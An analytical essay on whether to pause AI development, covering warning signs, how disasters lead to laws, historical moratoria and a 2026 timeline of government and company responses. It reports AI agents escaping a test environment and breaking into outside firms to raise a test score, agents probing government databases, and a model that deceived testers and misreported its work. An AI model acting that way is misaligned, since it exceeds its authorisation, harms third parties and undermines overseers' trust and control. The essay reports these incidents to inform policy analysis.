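Bostrom calls these outcomes quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They couldn't all happen at once, since a pause that collapses can't also become permanent. Reducing one danger can also increase another. For instance, strict international inspections would make secret and military projects less likely but leave nowhere for AI development to continue if the pause lasted too long.

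He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who see that research as an acceptable alternative to a pause. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if a mass movement against AI brings it about than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is a problem for campaigners, who rely on public pressure because officials have done so little without it.

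## Do warnings come early enough, and do they change policy?

Plans to pause AI development later, or to stop when a set condition is met, depend on a warning that arrives in time and that people act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that people who wait for a clear sign that advanced AI is near will wait until it is too late.

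### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Yet people leave a building when an alarm rings and often sit still when they see smoke. Yudkowsky thinks this is because everyone knows that everyone else hears the alarm too, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving.

He drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups, although the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. Each student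 seems to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Later research has narrowed this finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and sometimes encouraged them. It also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents. The psychologist Daniel Stalder corrected a small error in an older review and found that, when bystanders could hardly communicate, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person. These results offer little reassurance about AI, because the evidence about AI is ambiguous, like the smoke, while a street fight is obviously an emergency. Stalder's result also depends on one helper being enough, as when someone needs an ambulance,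 and a single worried researcher can't slow down an industry.

Yudkowsky expected the evidence to stay ambiguous until the end, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, but he did so in 1942.

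Yudkowsky also doubted that AI researchers had any real basis for their forecasts. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation within 121 years. A random subset were asked about every task instead, and their answer was 44 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the estimate for occupations should not have been later. At one conference, after a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. AI passed 90% in 2019, a little after the two years were up.

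### What has happened since 2017

Yudkowsky has been right that people would not agree on a sign that AGI is imminent. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving. AI has now done all of these, and people still do not agree. The article suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could work as an alarm if enough people accepted it as one beforehand. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and experts still disagreed. In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

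Yudkowsky was less accurate about who would sound worried. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep writing articles telling people not to fret about the destruction of all life. Instead, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei that development should slow. Yudkowsky also thought that any general panic would be unrelated to real progress, and that a Hollywood film might set it off. But public concern jumped in 2023 as ChatGPT spread, and the alarm of 2026 followed real incidents.

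Many people now find it socially safe to say that AI is dangerous, even though there has been no alarm that everyone accepts. Yudkowsky's standard for an alarm was very high, since he was looking for a sign that "everyone knows and agrees on". Governments often pass laws on subjects people disagree about. A warning incident, such as an AI system breaking out of a laboratory, may be enough to cause a slowdown if it persuades the people who can decide on one.

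### When disasters produce laws

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explained new laws by three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often years before there is demand for them. The politics stream covers elections, the national mood and who holds office. A law becomes likely when the three come together, and Kingdon thought such opportunities were usually brief. A disaster can quickly change the problem stream, but it doesn't by itself produce a workable policy or change who holds office.

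In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied disasters as "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare, and either do harm or reveal the chance of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as politicians. Birkland found that an event's effect depends a lot on whether an organised group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after big earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

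In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills since the 1970s and was stuck on whether a federal law should override stricter state liability laws. After the spill, supporters of the override gave way. The final Oil Pollution Act passed both houses without a vote against it and required new tankers to have double hulls. President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990, nearly 17 months after the accident.

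In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil. The government halted deepwater drilling within six weeks, lifted the halt that October and tightened its own rules. But Congress passed no comparable safety law. The House approved a bill in July, but the Senate never voted on it, partly because senators from oil states objected to removing the limit on companies' liability. In November the Republicans, most of whom had opposed the bill, won the House.

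The size of the disaster clearly didn't decide the outcome. In 1989 Congress had bills it had already considered many times, and it could settle its main dispute with one concession. In 2010 it had to write new rules a few months before an election, and the administration's measures had made legislation somewhat less urgent. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

Congress's response to oil spills counts against one of Yudkowsky's arguments. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution that ignores an obvious problem will usually respond badly to the next prod too. Congress delayed acting on oil spills for more than a decade, but a single prod then led it to pass a good law.

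### How fast the US government stopped a model

By the summer of 2026, the US government had restricted AI models once. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that people had missed for almost two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry.

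At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer within hours, just days after Fable 5 launched, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Officials used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad, so they didn't need a new law.

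The government had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Anthropic resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Trump had signed an order that month that let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them.

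After two weeks, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Anthropic's Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. In return, Anthropic said it would give federal testers its future models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

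So the government can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. Grace's worry that governments can't stop AI quickly looks wrong for releases, but it remains untested for training, because the order did not stop Anthropic from developing its models. A long ban on foreign employees using the models would probably have slowed the company's research, but this one was short.

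The episode also reflects poorly on the government's judgement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak that had uncovered a few minor flaws, all of them already known, that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had a commercial reason to play down the problem. If the account is roughly right, officials acted very fast on thin evidence. They were also worried about hackers misusing a model, not about a model escaping control.

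### The July break-in and the companies' response

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents had been trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

This was a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was sudden and revealed the chance of greater harm, but nobody died and the victims were technology firms that most voters had never heard of. It was still a useful warning, because the agents did something their developers had not authorised, people found out, and the damage was small enough to repair. It is weaker evidence that people would also catch a more capable system, since these agents were trying to raise a test score and had no larger plan to hide.

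The people who build AI reacted strongly. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. Within days he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with the White House the need to pace AI development. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier".

More incidents soon came to light. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter hostile to the big AI companies, reports that OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare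 system, and had posted users' images on public sites without the company's knowledge. If agents can do this for months before the public hears of it, such incidents may not give early warning.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as it confirmed on 28 September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that in tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It gave up less easily on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it didn't meet the company's standard for staying within the limits of a task. The warning came before the model reached any customers, and OpenAI acted on it, but the company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself.

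The day after this news, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the rest. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had promised the government would not limit AI development. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, so the accord could become a first draft of regulation. It currently doesn't require any company to slow down or stop for any reason.

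### Congress after the break-in

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut their systems down. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in the House the same month. It would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the government a clear power over development, which the June order did not use.

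In the Senate, three attempts failed within about two weeks:

- On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy refused because it would cause more delay.
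- The Republican leaders John Thune and Ted Cruz had been negotiating a broader bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said that no committee could take up the bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).
- At the end of the month a Republican objection blocked a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports.

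A failed request for unanimous consent is weak evidence of opposition, since few disputed bills could pass that way. The stalled talks matter more, because they involved the Senate's majority leader and the chairman of the relevant committee. Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), companies would have to take reasonable care to prevent harm, government auditors could test their products, and the government might be able to block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. The proposal would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. The same kind of dispute over whether federal law should override state law had held up the oil-spill bills for years before the *Exxon Valdez*.

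In Kingdon's terms, the break-in mainly changed the problem stream. Several solutions existed, but most were new, and their sponsors disagreed about who should have the power to stop a company. The political conditions were worse, since the House was due to sit for only one more week before the election and Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules because he considered existing powers sufficient. This looks more like 2010 than 1989. One difference from 2010 is that incidents have kept coming, which may help the bills' supporters. After the *Exxon Valdez*, several smaller spills off other coasts helped keep Congress interested.

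Agencies and states could act without Congress. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain their agents and what they disclose. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. Like the order in June, both actions used existing powers. A court case may take years, but it could make carelessness expensive even if Congress does nothing.

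### Public opinion after the break-in

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In that poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

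These polls can't show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind. In May, before the break-in, 71% told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's poll afterward. A warning would be unlikely to reduce concern, so the seven-point gap more likely comes from differences in the pollsters' methods and wording.

A fair comparison of survey results before and after OpenAI's disclosure requires asking the same question in the same words. The long-running Pew and Annenberg surveys both finished their latest waves in the month before the disclosure, so they have no results from after it yet, but their next waves will have an excellent baseline.

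YouGov's question about extinction is the closest evidence available for now. Between 2023 and September, concern rose among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. Other events in the three years between the surveys could also explain the rise, so nobody can attribute it to one incident. But since concern hardly changed among conservatives, the incident probably didn't alarm the whole country.

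Concern about control is widespread. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Just under half gave the same importance to competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. But people could call every goal important, so these answers don't measure what they would give up to achieve one.

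### Whether AI safety moved votes in November

NBC's exit poll in November suggests that AI mattered to many voters, but its question was too different from the one in The Argument's June poll for a comparison to show whether AI had become more important to them.

Even if AI became much more salient, safety concerns may not have been the reason. The exit poll grouped AI with data centers, which were prominent in several major races and had faced growing local opposition since before July. Wiblin's modest estimate of AI's role in the result covers all complaints about AI, not only those about safety.

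Voters who did care about safety also had trouble knowing which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. Trump was easier to blame, since 67% disapproved of his performance on AI, but he wasn't on the ballot. These figures don't show that AI safety decided any seat.

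### Who moved first

The main responses to the July break-in came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 |
| 28 July | Company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | 7 |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown | 53 |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | 69 |
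| 29 September | Trump and six company leaders sign the voluntary accord | 70 |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission discloses its investigation | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

Individual politicians responded quickly, but a bill from two members changes nothing until Congress passes it. Among those with the power to act, insiders acted first. OpenAI paused some training almost immediately, and the employees' letter came nine weeks before the accord. It is hard to tell when the public reacted, because no poll measured opinion both just before and just after.

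Over a longer period the order changes, because most Americans already supported a six-month pause in April 2023, more than three years before company employees asked the government even to prepare for a slowdown. But people risk nothing by answering a poll. The government acted first only once, in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models 39 days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Insiders therefore seem to respond to warning incidents more reliably than other groups, probably because they understand them soonest. They are also the most held back by competition, which is why so many of them are asking governments to act.

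The other difficulty is that AI may advance faster than policy can respond. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have more than doubled between the break-in and the end of November, while Congress passed nothing. Even a response as successful as the one to the *Exxon Valdez* would be slow. The Oil Pollution Act took nearly 17 months, and in that time the horizon would grow about 25-fold, from 27 hours to almost 700, or roughly four months of full-time human work.

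## Does an early pause make a later one easier or harder?

If laws take that long, people who want a pause may have to ask for one before most politicians see the need. Shulman thinks a pause at that stage would use up some of the willingness to pause, making a later one less likely, while Grace thinks it would build that willingness and make a later one more likely.

An early pause can make a later one harder, because a developer can use up its lead only once, but also easier, because inspectors and legal powers can outlast the first pause. The main dispute is about political support for a later pause, which an early one could increase or reduce.

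Evan Hubinger thinks support grows with each success. In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (Hubinger, 2022), he cites research on US presidents in which success in Congress led to more success, higher approval and lasting gains for the president's party. People who see someone get things done expect that person to do so again. But a failed attempt has the opposite effect, so he recommends starting with small, clear wins.

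In American politics, passing a major law can also hurt the party that passes it. President Obama got his health care law through Congress in March 2010, and his party lost the House that November. *One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues, 2012) compared Democrats who had voted for the law with Democrats who hadn't, and estimated that the law may have lost the party its majority. The law survived. A pause could similarly create lasting institutions while the politicians who voted for it lose their seats.

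### When an early pause pays

A simple calculation, which neither side has proposed, shows how much an early pause can reduce support for a later one and still be worthwhile. Let a be the reduction in the chance of catastrophe from an early pause, and b the reduction from a late one. Let q be the chance of a late pause if there is no early one, and r the chance if there is.

Without an early pause, the expected benefit is qb. With one, it is a + rb. The early pause is therefore worthwhile when

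a > (q − r)b

Suppose a late pause is worth five times as much as an early one, so b = 5a. The early pause is then worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a late one by 20 percentage points or more. If that chance would otherwise be 50%, it has to stay above 30%. If Grace is right that an early pause makes a late one more likely (r > q), any early pause with some value of its own is worthwhile.

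Shulman would probably choose a larger ratio. If a late pause is worth 20 times as much as an early one, the early pause does net good only if it lowers the chance of the late one by less than five percentage points, and nobody can forecast politics that precisely.

The chance of a late pause also can't fall below zero. If a late pause is worth five times as much as an early one (b = 5a) and has less than a 20% chance of happening to begin with, an early pause is worthwhile even if it makes a later one impossible. Anyone who agrees with Dickens that a later pause would be harder to get therefore has less to lose by pausing early.

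The result changes if the early pause does harm, as a unilateral one might by helping less careful rivals. Suppose it does as much harm as the early pause above did good, so a is negative and b is five times as large in magnitude. The early pause is then worthwhile only if it *raises* the chance of a late pause by more than 20 points, which is impossible if that chance is already 80% or higher.

An early pause can also be harmless in itself but use up the leader's head start, making a later unilateral pause shorter. Suppose the late pause again had a 50% chance and was worth 5a, where a is the value of the early pause. If the early pause halves the late pause's value, it is worthwhile only if it also raises the chance of the late pause above 60%.

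These cases all assume that campaigners get the early pause. Suppose they have only a 10% chance of getting it, that success wouldn't affect the chance of a later pause, and that b is again 5a. Then the campaign is worthwhile only if failure lowers the chance of a later pause by less than about 2.2 percentage points. If failure raises that chance, because more people have heard the idea, the campaign is worthwhile even with no chance of getting the early pause. So when success is unlikely, how failure affects the chance of a later pause matters much more than how success affects it.

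### The biologists' moratorium

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. The danger was hypothetical, and most of the public had never heard of the technique.

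As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause for the seven months until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in 1976 and started relaxing them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

Public alarm came after the scientists' warning. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed Berg's letter, later regretted the whole affair.

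Some of the biologists behind this false alarm later called for restraint again, although the usual theory predicts that a false alarm would make them reluctant to do so. In 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, another signer, joined a group that strongly discouraged scientists from making genetic changes that children would inherit. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in 2018 that he had made such changes anyway. The next year, 45 years after the first call for restraint, Berg and 17 others called for a moratorium.

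Asilomar is a poor guide to AI, although people compare the two more often than any other case. In 1974 the biotechnology industry barely existed, and the scientists' main funder could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. It cites Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Asilomar suggests that a false alarm need not destroy experts' willingness to pause, but it offers little evidence about companies.

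### The nuclear test moratorium

By 1958 scientists knew that atmospheric nuclear tests spread radioactive strontium, which got into milk and children's bones. They disagreed about how many people it would harm. The public was worried, and in an April 1957 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans favoured stopping hydrogen bomb tests if every other country did.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium held for 34 months without inspections or a signed agreement, although France exploded its first bomb in 1960. American public support ended sooner, and by July 1961 Gallup found the public two to one in favour of resuming tests.

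The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing first, on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret. Within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history. The US resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. In 1962 countries carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the US had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

The breakdown of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 did not prevent a later agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the US would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and in August the US, the UK and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests there, in space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The negotiators could use nearly five years of work on detection and draft terms, much of it done during the moratorium. They had also learned that countries could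 detect atmospheric tests from far away but not all underground ones, so the treaty allowed underground tests.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably did more than the moratorium to produce the treaty. The treaty may then have used up support for a complete ban. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how American activism against nuclear weapons faded after 1963. Testing continued underground, where it no longer contaminated milk with strontium.

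Of the four cases, this one is closest to a pause agreed between the US and China, because powerful rivals stopped something they valued. But only three rivals were involved, all were governments, and none made a profit from testing. A nuclear explosion is also far easier to detect than AI research. The Soviet Union's secret preparations are the most worrying parallel. During an AI pause, a country could keep improving its training methods and be ready to start a huge training run on the day it left.

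### CFCs before the ozone hole

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but the news alarmed many Americans, who bought fewer sprays. In 1975 one manufacturer, S. C. Johnson, dropped CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to pass a ban. The federal government banned nearly all CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted.

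The ban on CFCs in spray cans held, but broader limits stalled. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on other uses of CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, but it lowered its estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The Reagan administration dropped the proposal, and DuPont, the largest producer, had already stopped looking for substitutes. Many people also thought that getting rid of the spray cans had solved the problem.

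In May 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to end almost all use of them.

The early spray ban made the problem seem solved, which probably delayed the second step. But it also gave the US and the other countries that had banned sprays a reason to want an international rule, since their companies had already given up a market that European companies still had. By 1983, before anyone had reported the ozone hole, those countries were proposing a worldwide ban on CFC sprays.

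Something similar could happen with AI, because a company that had to slow down under American law would have a strong interest in a treaty that slowed its foreign rivals. The comparison is imperfect because spray cans had cheap alternatives, and DuPont later expected to profit from selling substitutes for other CFCs. An AI company has nothing comparable to sell in place of a more capable model.

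### Gain-of-function research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, virologists make viruses more dangerous or more contagious to learn how natural ones might change. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

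In 2014, workers at a US government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. Nobody fell ill, and the public was more worried about Ebola that autumn. But groups of scientists were pressing for limits, and in October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on flu, SARS and MERS. The halt affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. After 38 months, in December 2017, the government replaced the halt with a special review for the riskiest proposals. Only a few projects went through that review.

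In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This was the field's third pause in 13 years, so the earlier pauses did not prevent later ones. The first two may have made the third easier, since officials in 2025 already had definitions and a list of worrying experiments to start from. But the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory was probably a much more important cause.

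This case shows how easily a government can pause work that it funds. The funding halt did not bind privately funded work or other countries. A comparable order would have little effect on AI companies, because they raise their money privately.

### What the four cases have in common

In every case, the early restraint was followed by some further restraint, or at least a serious attempt at it. This mildly supports Grace's view, but these cases may be famous partly because of what came later. A pause that turned people against further restraint would give writers much less to cover, so we would be less likely to hear about it.

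New alarms were also a major cause of later action. Without the missile crisis, the ozone hole or COVID-19, the earlier pauses might have led to nothing more. An early pause doesn't usually seem to make a later one impossible, and technical and legal work seems to survive best. Public support is much less durable, as Kennedy and the CFC campaigners both found.

Delay may matter more for AI than it did for nuclear testing or CFCs. Nearly two years passed between the collapse of the nuclear test moratorium and the test ban treaty, and nine between the ban on CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol. If an early AI pause caused a backlash that lasted even two years, the best time for a second pause might pass before the backlash faded.

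### False alarms and fatigue

Tornado warnings allow a more direct test of whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are followed by no tornado in the warned area. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower false-alarm rates. Where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and other differences.

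*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US, that the local false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people said they took shelter. People didn't know the rate, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they are. But *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), based on telephone interviews with 804 people, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act on a warning, even though they too misjudged the rate.

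Deaths are a better measure than what people tell a researcher, so a modest "cry wolf" effect seems more likely than none. The effect may be larger for AI because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas people who ignore one tornado siren still know tornadoes are real because they have seen the damage. But it may also be smaller, because a government would impose very few AI pauses, while tornado warnings come several times a year.

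COVID-19 restrictions are a closer match for a repeated pause, because each round placed a burden on people. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020. People kept up precautions better when they were less burdensome. Mask-wearing kept increasing, while physical distancing fell somewhat as the months passed, then rose again towards the end of the year.

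Italy repeatedly moved its regions between tiers of COVID-19 restrictions from November 2020 to May 2021. In *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022) used location data to track movement there. Compliance fell over time in every tier, and about twice as fast in the strictest tier as in the mildest.

People can comply and still turn against the authorities. *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western countries between September 2020 and July 2021. People who felt more worn out by the restrictions trusted their government less and had more sympathy for protests against it. In the US, Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021.

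Those laws are a serious problem for Grace's claim that a first pause leaves machinery behind, because angry legislators used them to dismantle part of the machinery that already existed. Since most people would hardly notice an AI pause, the companies and their investors would feel most of the fatigue, and they are better than the average citizen at getting laws changed.

### The small pauses of 2026

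AI has now had a few short pauses. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that, after lifting June's export controls on two of Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises, which included reporting any malicious use of the models. A second restriction would therefore need much less preparation than the first.

The episode could also have taught companies to avoid the government. *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay by Leicht, calls American policy a "licensing regime by executive fiat" that is harsh at some moments and lax when politicians lose interest or companies use their best models only internally. If companies learn to keep strong models to themselves, a later pause will be harder to enforce.

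After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs and research continued, while the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

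On 7 August OpenAI also said it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards against people misusing it for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had promised this before. OpenAI's cancelled release followed in September, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

Hubinger would predict this pattern, with each small success making the next one easier. The pattern would also fit companies simply responding to more dangerous models, and several months of events aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, companies were still willing to pause after the first time. But these pauses required little sacrifice, and a company that has stopped one kind of training for two weeks hasn't shown that it would stop for a year.

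### What the 2023 letter did to later calls

The open letter of March 2023 is the best available example of a failed call for a pause. The companies went on to build models much stronger than GPT-4, and no disaster followed in the next three years. One of Bostrom's worries is that unheeded warnings discredit the people who give them. If they do, the letter should have discredited its signatories.

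There are some signs that it did. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, recounts that people who warned of extinction came to be dismissed as "AI doomers". Researchers who study present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had criticized the letter from the start for dwelling on hypothetical dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices became prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that their extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. He didn't name the letter, and he had reason to dislike it because he heads a company it would have paused. But Mowshowitz, who is far more sympathetic to such warnings, also calls the letter a mistake in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

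Elmore disagrees. She said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that not publishing the letter would have been a huge mistake, though the institute wrote the letter, so she had a friendly audience. Her view fits what happened in September 2026, when the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk, one of the four leaders, had signed the letter, and nobody seems to have held that against him. He said "Dario is right" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

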